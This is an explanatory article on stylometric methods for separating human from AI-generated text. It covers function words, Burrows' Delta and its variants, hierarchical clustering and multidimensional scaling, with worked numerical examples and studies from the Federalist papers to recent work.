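# Stylometric clustering of human and AI-generated text: how it separates them and where they overlap

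## What stylometry is and why it is applied to AI-written text

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style through countable features, such as how often the word "of" occurs per thousand words. Scholars have used it mainly to work out who wrote anonymous or disputed works. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They test whether machine-written texts form their own groups when a computer sorts a mix of human and machine texts by style alone, without information about who or what wrote each text.

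Subject matter is a poor guide to whether a person or a language model wrote a text, because a model can write about almost any subject on request. Style might be a better guide. In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2025) used stylometry to compare short stories by people and by models because it deals with how a text is put together, not what it is about. Counting words also avoids arguments over literary merit, on which readers of the same story can easily disagree.

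### The Federalist papers

The best-known stylometric study concerns the Federalist papers, 77 essays published in newspapers in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them under the pen name "Publius". Historians generally credit 43 of the essays to Hamilton, 14 to Madison and five to Jay, and regard three as joint work. The other 12 were disputed because Hamilton and Madison gave conflicting lists of who wrote which essays.

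The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied those 12 essays in their 1964 book *Inference and Disputed Authorship*. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), a journal article summarising the work, reports that the obvious measures had failed. In the undisputed papers, for example, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Individual words distinguished the two men better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand. "War" didn't help, because both men used it often when writing about armies and rarely when writing about voting.

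Their main method turned each word's rate into odds, and one of their own illustrations shows how. Suppose that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and that a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives that count a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. The word therefore favours Madison by about 10 to 1. If the words behave independently of one another, the odds from different words can simply be multiplied, and many weak indications make a strong one. (Words are not quite independent, and Mosteller and Wallace estimated how far this inflated their figures.)

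With 30 words, the odds favoured Madison for all 12 papers. The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1 after the two statisticians had lowered the figure to correct for known sources of exaggeration. A handful of very common words, among them "to", "of", "by" and "on", contributed the most evidence, although the statisticians had expected much of it to come from rarer, more distinctive words such as "whilst".

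That finding has held up. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) reanalyzed the same essays using numerical representations of text from modern language models, including GPT and Llama. A much smaller statistical model based on function words outperformed all of them on papers held out for testing. The smaller model also pointed to Madison.

### Why function words

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "and", carry grammar more than subject matter. There is no agreed list. Mosteller and Wallace started from 70, along with other candidates. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that many researchers instead use the most frequent words (MFW) in the collection under study, often the top 100 or 200. In English, these are mostly function words.

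Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, gives the usual reasons for using function words to identify authors. Everyone writing in the same language and period has to use the same ones, so any two of their texts can be compared. Function words make up less than 0.04% of the English vocabulary but over half of the words in daily speech, so even a fairly short text contains many of them. Their rates depend less on topic than those of nouns or verbs. Writers also seem to choose them without much conscious thought, so they reveal habit and are hard to fake.

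The argument from habit is the weakest of these. Kestemont points out that the psychological evidence comes from readers, who tend to overlook the "f" in "of" when asked to count every "f" in a sentence, and that writers may pay more attention. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, adds that writers of carefully edited prose have probably reread every "the" many times, and that a habit can be unconscious without being unique to one person.

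Grieve's own explanation is register, the variety of language that goes with a situation or genre. He compared 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative columnists of similar background who wrote for the same British paper. Function words separated the two men along nearly the same lines as a set of grammatical features that linguists use to distinguish registers such as conversation and news reporting. Grieve concludes that the two columnists were writing in slightly different registers. Two writers are a narrow basis for a general theory, but this account is easier to extend to language models than the older one, which depends on unconscious habits. It requires only that a model's output lean towards one register more than a person's writing on the same task would.

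Stylometric features also vary in how much they depend on topic. In a preliminary study, Mosteller and Wallace selected words using about half of the papers of known authorship and tested them on the rest. Ordinary function words separated the two authors by 3.5 standard deviations on the first half and 2.5 on the second, while for one group of more meaningful words the separation fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Function words held up much better, but Mosteller and Wallace still warned that pronouns and auxiliary verbs were "dangerously contextual". Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey last revised in September 2026, cites a study of Greek newspaper articles by two authors in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang concludes that no feature is inherently free of topic, and that much depends on how researchers count, compare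 and test it. Studies of AI-written text should therefore give people and models the same assignment, because otherwise a difference in subject can be mistaken for a difference in style.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, begins its account of these systems with this ability. The user supplies some text, called a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or only a piece of one. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

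A model therefore makes at least several hundred such picks to write a 500-word story, and a large share of them are function words. Its probabilities for "the" or "of" across all those contexts largely determine the rates that a stylometrist later measures. Because the picks are partly random, one model can produce many different stories from a single prompt, which gives stylometrists a spread of machine texts to measure.

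Learning to predict text in this way is called pre-training, and a model with no other training is a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If the prompt is "Write a short story about a lighthouse", a plausible continuation is "of no more than 2,000 words and post it to the address below", because the line could well come from a competition notice. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to respond to the request, in this case with a story. For example, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* explains that the company made ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 with the help of human demonstrations of good answers and human comparisons between answers. Other developers have used feedback from AI models for the same purpose.

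This second stage could well change style as well as behaviour, since whoever compares the answers will favour some ways of writing over others. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) makes the difference between base and instruction-tuned models one of its main questions. Most people use only instruction-tuned models, and a result for one kind may not hold for the other. A model's name does not always show which kind an experiment used. "GPT-3.5", for example, can mean either the base model or the tuned version that people used as a chatbot.

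### Clustering, classification and attribution

Studies of AI-written text use stylometry for three tasks, and readers can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

Clustering groups texts by similarity, without using any information about where they came from. Mosteller and Wallace did not attempt this, but at the end of their article they listed "factoring a collection of essays into component groups of similar authors" among the problems that still needed original ideas. Many clustering procedures will divide any collection, even one with no real divisions, so the researcher must then check whether the groups match the true origins of the texts. They may match something else, such as topic or length. The choice of features can decide the outcome. Wang describes a study of the Hebrew Bible in which clustering by the choice between synonyms separated the chapters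 of Jeremiah from those of Ezekiel with 91% accuracy, while clustering by overall word counts did little better than chance.

In classification, the researcher gives a program, called a classifier, a set of texts labelled "human" or "machine", and the program looks for the combination of features that best separates them. The classifier is then judged by how often it labels new texts correctly. Testing on new texts is essential, as the shrinking gaps in Mosteller and Wallace's preliminary study show. The success rate must also be compared with a baseline, because in a collection with four machine texts for every human one, a program that always answers "machine" is right 80% of the time.

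A classifier can sometimes separate human and machine texts that clustering leaves mixed together. Suppose the two kinds of text differ reliably in their use of three words, while their use of 97 others varies widely from text to text. A classifier can learn from labeled examples to rely on the three. A clustering program that gives all 100 words equal weight may miss the difference because the other 97 vary so much. When machine texts do form their own groups without labels, this suggests that their difference from human texts is among the larger ones in the collection, at least for the features the researcher chose to count.

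Attribution assigns a text to a named author. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, his introduction to a reissue of Mosteller and Wallace's book, describes it as a special form of text classification in which each class consists of one author's works. It differs from other text classification because it usually has to support a conclusion about one particular document. Success means naming the right author, preferably with a measure of how strong the evidence is.

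Attribution gets harder as the number of candidates grows. According to Wang, methods based on a few hundred features have exceeded 90% accuracy with 50 candidates and a few thousand words of known writing from each, but with 100,000 bloggers the correct blogger ranked first only about one time in five. The standard task also assumes that the true author is among the candidates. Historical records made that assumption reasonable for the Federalist papers. It is much less safe for a text of unknown origin today, which might come from any of a large number of people or models, or from a person who edited a model's draft. Researchers can allow for this by including "none of the candidates" as a possible result, or by testing only whether one particular candidate wrote the text, which is called verification.

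Some studies run several of these tasks on one collection. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, mapped French fiction by style without using labels. They then trained classifiers to tell human from machine texts, to identify which model produced a text, and to identify the novelist who wrote it or whom the model was told to imitate.

### Two claims about machine style

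Researchers often claim both that machine texts are stylistically distinct from human texts and that they vary less among themselves than human texts do. O'Sullivan reported both patterns for his collection of stories, with a few exceptions from GPT-3.5.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that two human texts are 1.2 apart on average on some measure of stylistic distance. If two machine texts average 0.7 apart, and a human and a machine text average 1.0, the machine texts are much more alike than the human ones, but they may still sit in the middle of the human range, as the work of one fairly typical writer would. If two machine texts instead average 1.2 apart, and a human and a machine text average 1.6, the machine texts are as varied as the human ones but form a separate group.

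The claims also require different comparisons. To test whether machine texts lie apart from human ones, a researcher needs human texts on the same subjects, in the same genre and of similar length. To test whether machine texts are uniform, the researcher must also choose whose variety to use as the standard. A hundred stories from one model could be compared with a hundred stories by a hundred people, or with a hundred by a single author. Stories by many people will usually vary more than stories by any one of them, so a model could look uniform in the first comparison and ordinary in the second.

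## How Burrows' Delta turns word counts into distances

Grouping texts by style requires a measure of how far apart any two of them are. The usual choice in literary stylometry is Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. It is the average absolute difference between two texts' standardised word rates, and a lower value means the texts are more alike. Burrows designed it for attribution, where the candidate with the lowest Delta from the disputed text is the most likely author. For clustering, the researcher computes Delta for every pair of texts.

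### From text to word rates

The first step is to split each text into tokens, usually single words in lower case, that can be counted. The way a text is split affects the counts. For example, stylo, a free stylometry package described in *Stylometry with R* (Eder, Rybicki and Kestemont, 2016), has a setting that splits "don't" into "do" and "n't". With this setting, "don't" adds one to the count of "do", as "do not" already does.

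The researcher then ranks the words in the whole collection by frequency and keeps the top n, using the same list for every text. Stylo uses 100 words by default. Finally, the researcher divides each word's count in a text by the text's length, so that long and short texts are comparable. A 300-word story with 15 uses of "the" has a rate of 5 per 100 words.

### The formula

Delta does not compare these rates directly. It first converts each one to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a text's rate for a word lies above or below the collection's average:

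zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here fᵢ(A) is the rate of word i in text A, μᵢ is the mean rate of that word across all texts in the collection, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of those rates. The Delta between texts A and B is then:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

The sum runs over all n words, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of each difference doesn't matter. Some researchers leave out the division by n, which changes the size of the distances but not their order, as long as n stays the same.

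This invented example applies the method to only three words in two human texts (H1 and H2) and two machine texts (G1 and G2). The table gives each word's rate per 100 words, with z-scores in parentheses.

| Word | H1 | H2 | G1 | G2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 (−1.00) | 5 (−1.00) | 7 (+1.00) | 7 (+1.00) | 6 | 1.00 |
| I | 4 (+1.00) | 4 (+1.00) | 2 (−1.00) | 2 (−1.00) | 3 | 1.00 |
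| and | 2 (−1.34) | 5 (+1.34) | 3 (−0.45) | 4 (+0.45) | 3.5 | 1.12 |

For H1 and G1, the z-scores differ by 2.00 for "the", 2.00 for "I" and 0.89 for "and". These add up to 4.89, and dividing by three gives a Delta of 1.63. Delta is also 1.63 for H2 and G2, and it is 1.93 for both H1–G2 and H2–G1. The two human texts are 0.89 apart and the two machine texts only 0.30. In this collection, the machine texts are separate from the human texts and more like each other than the human texts are.

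These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of texts. The stylo package divides by one less than that number, which would make every distance in this example about 13% smaller without changing their order.

### What z-scoring does

Without z-scores, the most common words would account for almost all of the distance between texts. Suppose that the human texts in the example also used "perhaps" 0.02 times per 100 words and the machine texts 0.06 times. The raw difference is 0.04, compared with 2 for "the". After z-scoring, both words show a gap of 2.00 between the groups, so they contribute equally to the distance.

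Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, tested how much this matters on three collections of novels, in English, French and German, each with three novels by each of 25 authors. They had a program sort each collection into 25 groups and scored how well the groups matched the authors, with chance at about zero and a perfect match at 100%. When the program used raw rates for the German novels, words beyond the hundred most frequent had almost no effect, and the groups matched the authors poorly. Z-scores made the groups match much better.

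Burrows wanted all the words to be "markers of potentially equal power", but Evert and colleagues found that his measure achieves this only roughly. Less common words contribute somewhat less to Delta than common ones, and words that occur in only a few texts contribute very little. Evert and colleagues think this is an advantage, because such words are often characters' names or other peculiarities of a single novel.

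Z-scoring can also make a small chance difference look like a major difference in style when a word's rate is normally very steady. *Delta Distance*, Eder's help page for stylo, gives the rates of five Latin words in two samples of the poet Juvenal and three of Tibullus. Between the two Juvenal samples, the rate of "et" ("and") differs by 0.21 and that of "est" ("is") by 0.17. But in z-scores, the difference in "est" is about nine times as large as the one in "et", because "est" hardly varies across the five samples.

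Every distance also depends on which other texts are in the collection. Suppose someone adds a fifth text to the invented example, an imitation of biblical narrative with "the" at 5, "I" at 4 and "and" at 10. The standard deviation of "and" rises from 1.12 to 2.79, so differences in its frequency add less to Delta. The Delta between H1 and H2 falls from 0.89 to 0.36, although neither text has changed. The Delta between H1 and G1 falls only from 1.63 to 1.48, so the human texts now look much more alike and the gap between the groups looks more pronounced.

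Delta is useless in the extreme case of a collection with only two texts. Each word whose frequency differs between them has z-scores of +1 and −1, so the Delta over those words is always 2, whether the texts are nearly identical or completely unlike. A Delta of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning, and researchers can't compare Delta values directly across studies.

The gap also depends on the proportion of human and machine-written texts in the collection. A word that perfectly separates the two groups produces a gap of 2.00 if machines wrote half the texts, and 2.50 if they wrote eight of every ten.

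### Delta as distance and as probability

In their 2006 conference paper *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon asked why such a simple formula works. They first noted that subtracting one z-score from another cancels out the mean. Delta is therefore the average difference in word rates, with each difference divided by that word's standard deviation. The other texts in the collection affect Delta only through those standard deviations.

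Geometrically, each text is a point in a space with one dimension per word. Delta adds up the differences between two texts along each dimension. This is called Manhattan distance because it is like the distance a person walks along a grid of streets. Euclidean distance, the straight line between the points, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Squaring gives much more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones.

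Stein and Argamon also interpret Delta in terms of probability. They assume that an author's rate for each word varies independently around a typical value, following a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Multiplying the probabilities for all the words then amounts to adding up the absolute differences, so the candidate with the lowest Delta is also the most probable author. This interpretation also assumes that the known text is typical of its author and that every author's rates vary to a similar degree. Stein and Argamon conclude that Delta should be used only on texts of one well-defined type, which is another reason to give people and models the same assignment.

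Shlomo Argamon developed this approach in a 2008 article. As Evert and colleagues explain, he showed that if word rates follow a bell curve, and some further assumptions hold, the squared Euclidean distance between two texts' z-scores has a known distribution when both have the same author. Quadratic Delta, which uses this distance, could therefore in principle provide a formal test of authorship. In the experiments on novels, it did no better than Burrows' Delta when they used up to about 500 words, and worse when they used more. Evert and colleagues also tried the scaling that Argamon's theory recommends for Burrows' Delta, and it produced worse groups than ordinary z-scores. The theory clarifies the assumptions behind Delta but doesn't explain why Delta works as well as it does.

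### Cosine Delta

The most successful alternative in these experiments was Cosine Delta. It uses the same z-scores but measures the angle between two texts as seen from the collection's average, regardless of how far each text lies from that average. One common version subtracts the cosine of the angle from 1, so the distance runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

Burrows' Delta and Cosine Delta can give different results for which texts are most alike. Suppose text A has z-scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for three words, text B has 1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, and text C has 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Burrows' Delta places A closer to C (0.33) than to B (1.00). Cosine Delta places A closer to B (0) than to C (0.67), because B departs from the average in the same pattern as A, only more strongly.

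Across all three languages, Cosine Delta matched novels to authors better than the other measures at every value of n tested, from 10 to 10,000, and its scores exceeded 90% over a wide range of n. Evert and colleagues traced the advantage to scaling each text's set of z-scores to the same overall size. Burrows' Delta did about as well once they applied the same scaling to it. They tentatively suggest that an author's style lies in the pattern of words used more or less than average, and that some of the author's books show this pattern more strongly than others.

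*Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017) continued the group's work with controlled experiments that treated the choice of words, the scaling and the distance measure as separate decisions. O'Sullivan's summary is that Burrows' Delta remains robust, while some variants do better in particular circumstances. He used the original measure in his own study.

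The choice between Burrows' Delta and Cosine Delta could affect the finding that machine texts are unusually uniform. Suppose two texts both lie very near the collection's average, one with z-scores of 0.1 and −0.1 for two words and the other with −0.1 and 0.1. The distance between them is 0.2 under Burrows' Delta, which makes them almost identical, but 2 under Cosine Delta, the largest possible value. If a model's stories are all close to average, they will form a tight group under Burrows' Delta but may not under Cosine Delta. A claim about uniformity is therefore more convincing if it holds under both.

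### Eder's Delta and TF-IDF

Eder's Delta gives more weight to the most common words. The code in stylo, *R/dist.eder.R* (2024), multiplies the z-scores for the most common word by (n + 1)/n and reduces the multiplier in equal steps to 2/n for the last word on the list. With 100 words, the weights run from 1.01 down to 0.02. Eder's Delta will therefore differ most from Burrows' Delta when two texts use "the" and "of" at similar rates but differ in words near the bottom of the list.

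TF-IDF, a standard weighting in search engines, has nearly the opposite effect. It multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that grows as the word becomes rarer across the collection, usually the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. For a word that appears in every text, the factor is log 1, or zero. In the invented example, all three words would therefore get zero weight, and the four texts would be identical. Some programs add one to the factor so that such words keep some weight, but TF-IDF still favours words that reveal a text's subject. That helps when searching for documents about lighthouses, but in a comparison of human and machine writing it could easily group texts by topic.

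### Jensen-Shannon distance

Jensen-Shannon distance comes from information theory and treats each text as a set of proportions that add up to 1. It compares each text with a midpoint between the two:

JS(A, B) = ½ × Σ (aᵢ log₂(aᵢ/mᵢ) + bᵢ log₂(bᵢ/mᵢ))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the proportions of word i in the two texts, and mᵢ is their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for texts with no words in common. Researchers often take its square root, which keeps the distances in the same order. In *Can we spot fake public comments generated by ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)?*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a Jensen-Shannon measure to compare Japanese comments by people and by GPT models on several kinds of features, including function words and sequences of parts of speech.

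The formula uses no z-scores, so once the researcher has fixed the list of features, the distance between two texts does not depend on the rest of the collection. To a close approximation, the formula squares each difference in proportions and divides it by the word's average proportion in the two texts. The drawback is that a single large difference can dominate the distance.

This is enough to change the answer in the invented example. The table below compares three measures. The Jensen-Shannon column includes a fourth category, "all other words", so that the proportions add up to 1.

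| Pair | Burrows' Delta | Cosine Delta | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1–H2 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.0050 |
| G1–G2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| H1–G1 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.0044 |
| H2–G2 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.0041 |
| H1–G2 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 0.0062 |
| H2–G1 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 0.0056 |

Both versions of Delta place each human text closest to the other human text. Jensen-Shannon divergence places each closest to a machine text, because the large difference in the frequency of "and" between H1 and H2 outweighs several smaller differences. An overlap between human and machine texts can therefore come from the choice of measure. With hundreds of words, a single word will rarely have so much influence, and the measures often agree. For example, in *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the work of Tirso de Molina*, Cavadas Docampo and Gamallo (2023) got similar results on Spanish plays from Burrows'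 Delta, Eder's Delta and Cosine Delta (which they call Würzburg distance).

### Rank-Turbulence Delta

Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, propose comparing the order of words instead of their rates. In one version, they divide each word's rate by its standard deviation and rank the words in each text by the result. For each word, they then calculate:

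|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the word's ranks in the two texts. Researchers choose the setting α, add up the results, and rescale the total to between 0 and 1. With α at 1, a word that moves from first to second place adds about 0.71 before rescaling, while one that moves from 100th to 200th adds only 0.07. A smaller α gives more influence to words further down the list and generally worked better.

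Pronin and Kazartsev tested the measure on the three collections of novels that Evert and colleagues used, and on 639 Russian works by 89 authors from the eighteenth to the twenty-first centuries. The measure performed about as well as Cosine Delta. They also introduced Jensen-Shannon Delta, which divides the rates by their standard deviations before applying the Jensen-Shannon formula, and it did at least as well as Burrows' Delta.

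The new measure is only as accurate as Cosine Delta, so the paper's method for breaking any of these distances down by word may be more useful for studies of AI writing. The breakdown is simple for Burrows' Delta. In the invented example, "the" and "I" each contribute 0.67 of the 1.63 between H1 and G1, and "and" contributes 0.30. If human and machine texts form separate groups, a researcher can use this breakdown to check whether grammar or subject matter separates them. The breakdown also seems fairly stable. When Pronin and Kazartsev compared Tolstoy with Dostoevsky by Burrows' Delta and changed n from 3,000 to 2,800 or 3,200, at least 28 of the 30 most influential words stayed the same.

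All of these comparisons used literary works by human authors, mostly novels. They are good evidence about which measure best identifies novelists, but weaker evidence about which one best separates a person's 300-word story from a chatbot's.

### How many words to count

When Delta is calculated from too few words, chance strongly affects the distances. In Eder's Latin example, five words are not enough to separate the poets. One Tibullus sample has a Delta of 1.07 from a Juvenal sample, but 1.28 and 1.80 from the other two Tibullus samples.

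A longer word list gives Delta more evidence, but it also includes more words that depend on a story's content. In the English novels that Evert and colleagues studied, the ten most common words were "the", "and", "to", "of", "a", "I", "in", "was", "that" and "he". The words at ranks 101 to 105 were "down", "might", "think", "such" and "made", and those at ranks 901 to 905 were "gold", "Robert", "sky", "couldn" (from "couldn't") and "honest". Z-scoring gives these words nearly as much weight as "the", so Delta with a large n can group stories because they mention gold or have a hero called Robert. O'Sullivan stopped at 100 words for this reason.

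Words tied to the subject may enter the list much sooner in a small collection of stories on one theme. Giving people and models the same assignment helps, but their plots may still differ, and a large n will then mix differences in plot with differences in style.

Even a very short word list partly reflects what a text is about. Mosteller and Wallace distrusted pronouns for this reason, and Eder and colleagues note that researchers often remove them. In the invented example, removing "I" raises the Delta between H1 and H2 to 1.34, and the Delta between H1 and G1 becomes 1.45, so most of the gap between human and machine texts disappears. That may be the right result if the human writers simply told their stories in the first person more often.

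Content words may also help distinguish authors. Evert and colleagues used the authors' names to select the words that best distinguished them, which gave between 234 and 381 words per language, including many content words. On a further set of mostly unfamiliar German authors, the 234 German words produced slightly better groups than the 2,000 most frequent words. But the selection also picked up Roman numerals from chapter headings in the English and French novels, and old spellings in the German ones.

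Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results with lists of 500 to 2,000 words, while Evert and colleagues concluded that nobody can know the best number in advance, because it depends on the language, the type of text and its length. Texts of a few hundred words are especially difficult, since most words on a list of 1,000 will not occur in them.

Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only words that occur in a large share of the texts, such as 80%, which removes most names. They can also repeat the analysis with different sets of words and keep only the groupings that appear in at least half of the runs. Eder and colleagues did this for 28 novels by Harper Lee, Truman Capote and other writers from the American South, using lists that ranged from the 100 most common words to the 3,000 most common. Lee's novels stayed stylistically consistent, although they came close to Capote's with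 some settings.

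## How distances are turned into clusters and maps

Researchers use a measure such as Burrows' Delta to calculate the distance between every pair of texts, and put the results in a table called a distance matrix. A collection of 100 stories has 4,950 distances, too many to take in by eye, so researchers summarise the matrix, usually as a tree that groups similar texts or a map that places them close together. Both lose information, and the choice of procedure affects what is lost.

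### Building a tree

Hierarchical clustering starts with each text in its own group. It merges the two closest groups, calculates the new group's distance from each of the others, and repeats this until only one group remains. The result is a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which the height of each join is the distance at which two groups merged.

The researcher has to choose a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one text from each group. In the four-text example, G1 and G2 merge first, at 0.30, and H1 and H2 merge next, at 0.89. The four distances between a human text and a machine text are 1.63, 1.63, 1.93 and 1.93, so the two groups join at their mean, 1.78. The tree has a human branch and a machine branch, which join well above the merges within them.

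It is easy to read too much into a dendrogram. Any branch can rotate at its join without changing the tree, so two texts printed side by side are not necessarily close. The procedure also never undoes a merge, as *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (Murtagh and Contreras, 2011) describes. If a tiny difference in distance decides an early merge, that merge stays in the tree even when later ones make it look like a poor choice.

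### What an overlap is

Suppose that a chatbot writes a fifth text, X, with 5.5 uses of "the", 3.5 of "I" and 3.5 of "and" per 100 words. On the original scaling, its z-scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. (Software would normally recalculate the z-scores for all five texts. Here that would raise every distance by about a tenth without changing their order.)

X is 0.78 from each human text and 1.15 from each machine text. Under average linkage, it merges with one human text at 0.78, the other human text joins them at 0.84, and the machine pair joins last, at 1.57. X is therefore in the human branch, although a machine wrote it. This is an overlap, meaning that a machine text falls in a branch or region made up mainly of human texts, or the reverse.

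The tree shows only that X is closer to these two human texts than to these two machine texts. X does not have an especially human style. Its rates for "the" and "I" are on the same side of the collection's average as those of the human texts, but only half as far from it. X is also closer to each human text than those two texts are to each other, because its rate for "and" lies between theirs.

A text at the collection's average for all three words would be 0.82 from each machine text and 1.11 from each human text. It would join the machine branch even though it had none of the machine texts' habits, because the machine texts in this collection lie closer to the average than the human texts do.

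Ties can also mislead. X is equally close to H1 and H2, so the software has to pick one of them for the first merge, perhaps by the order of the files. The tree will then make X seem especially similar to that text.

### Other linkage rules

Single linkage defines the distance between two groups as the smallest distance between any text in one and any text in the other, while complete linkage uses the largest. The table shows the heights at which the five texts merge under each rule.

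| Merge | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| X and one human text | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The other human text joins | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| The two branches join | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.93 |

All three linkage rules produce the same groups here, but the gap between the groups looks different under each. Without X, the ambiguous text, the two branches would join at 1.63 under single linkage, 1.78 under average linkage and 1.93 under complete linkage. Adding X lowers the final join by 0.48 under single linkage and by 0.21 under average linkage, and has no effect under complete linkage.

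The rules can also disagree about which group a text belongs to. Suppose that in another collection two human texts are 0.5 apart and two machine texts are 0.3 apart. A fifth text is 0.6 from one human text, 1.0 from the other, and 0.7 from each machine text. Single linkage puts it with the human texts, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. Average and complete linkage put it with the machine texts, because its mean and largest distances from them are both 0.7, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 from the human texts. The linkage rule therefore determines whether this collection contains an overlap.

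Schöch (2023), in *Dear fellow stylometrists, let's drop the dendrogram and cherish the distance matrix*, describes a real case of this kind. He used Cosine Delta to compare 30 English novels, three by each of ten authors. One program grouped all three Nesbit novels together, while another put one of them with novels by Trollope. That novel was 0.94 and 0.95 from the other Nesbit novels, and 0.88, 0.99 and 1.00 from the Trollope novels. Its closest neighbour was by Trollope, but on average it was very slightly closer to Nesbit. Among the other nine authors, novels were typically 0.48 to 0.72 apart if they shared an author and 1.01 to 1.12 apart if they didn't. The novel did not closely resemble either group, but every text has to go somewhere in a tree. Schöch recommends checking the distance matrix before interpreting any such placement.

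Single linkage is prone to chaining. Given seven drafts that lead step by step from a chatbot's story to a person's complete rewrite, each 0.3 from the next, single linkage joins them all at 0.3, even if the first and last are 1.8 apart. *Distributed Lance-William Clustering Algorithm* (2017) describes the typical clusters of single linkage as "long" and those of complete linkage as "round". Complete linkage has the opposite problem, since one unusual text can make its whole group look distant. O'Sullivan chose average linkage for his short stories as a compromise between compact groups and chaining, and *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) notes that many people consider average linkage one of the best rules in practice.

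### Ward linkage

At each step, Ward linkage merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total spread within groups, measured by squared distances from each group's centre. This calculation assumes Euclidean distance, but Burrows' Delta is a Manhattan distance. Average, single and complete linkage work with any distance.

Ward linkage nevertheless does well on literary texts. Ochab, Byszuk and colleagues compared linkage rules on six collections with known groups in *Identifying Similarities in Text Analysis*. Three were the English, French and German novels that Evert and colleagues used, and the other three each contained two broad types of text, such as French comedies and tragedies or Latin verse and prose. Ward linkage matched the known groups best in every test, with both Burrows' Delta and Cosine Delta. It is also the default in the stylo package.

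Hierarchical clustering can produce groups even when the data contain none. In *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering*, Tokuda, Comin and Costa (2020) generated sets of 500 random points without separate clusters and checked whether each linkage rule would still produce two substantial ones. Ward linkage did worst, with false clusters in 82% of the data sets, and single linkage produced them least often. The points had only two to ten dimensions, while a typical stylometric study has 100 or more, one for each word measured, so the exact figure may not apply there.

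The two results are compatible. Ward linkage is good at recovering real groups, but it also tends to produce groups where none exist. Ochab and colleagues knew in advance that their collections had groups. A researcher testing whether human and machine texts form groups at all can't assume this, so two neat branches in a Ward tree are weak evidence that the groups are real.

The heights in a Ward tree also need careful interpretation. In Murtagh and Contreras's formula, the dissimilarity between two groups is the squared distance between their centres, multiplied by the product of the group sizes and divided by their sum. The multiplier is one half for two single texts and 25 for two groups of 50 texts. A very tall final join may therefore reflect the size of the collection as much as any difference in style.

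Päpcke, Weitin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Stylometric similarity in literary corpora*, however, that the grouping depends even more on the measure of similarity than on the clustering method.

### Maps from multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places texts on a plane so that the distances between them approximate the measured ones. In one common version, the software starts with a rough arrangement and moves the points until it can't reduce the mismatch any further. The usual measure of the mismatch is called stress:

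stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

Here δᵢⱼ is the measured distance between texts i and j, dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 means the map is exact.

Even the four-text example does not fit on a plane exactly. In the best-fitting arrangement, the distances of 1.63 between human and machine texts become about 1.73, and those of 1.93 become about 1.82. The stress is about 0.06, and the two groups remain clearly separate. By a common rule of thumb, 0.05 is good and 0.2 is poor, but stress usually rises as texts are added, so a single cut-off does not suit every collection. Because stress is an overall figure, a map with low stress can still misplace a few texts, including the ones that seem to overlap.

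A study of 100 words gives each text 100 coordinates, but a map has only two, so it can't always preserve the distances between texts. Four texts can all be equally far apart in the full data, but no more than three points can be equally far apart on a plane. In the example, H1 and H2 differ only in "and", so a map that showed only the differences in "the" and "I" would put them at the same point, although they are 0.89 apart in the full data. A real collection has dozens of such differences, and two texts that touch on the map may be far apart in many of them.

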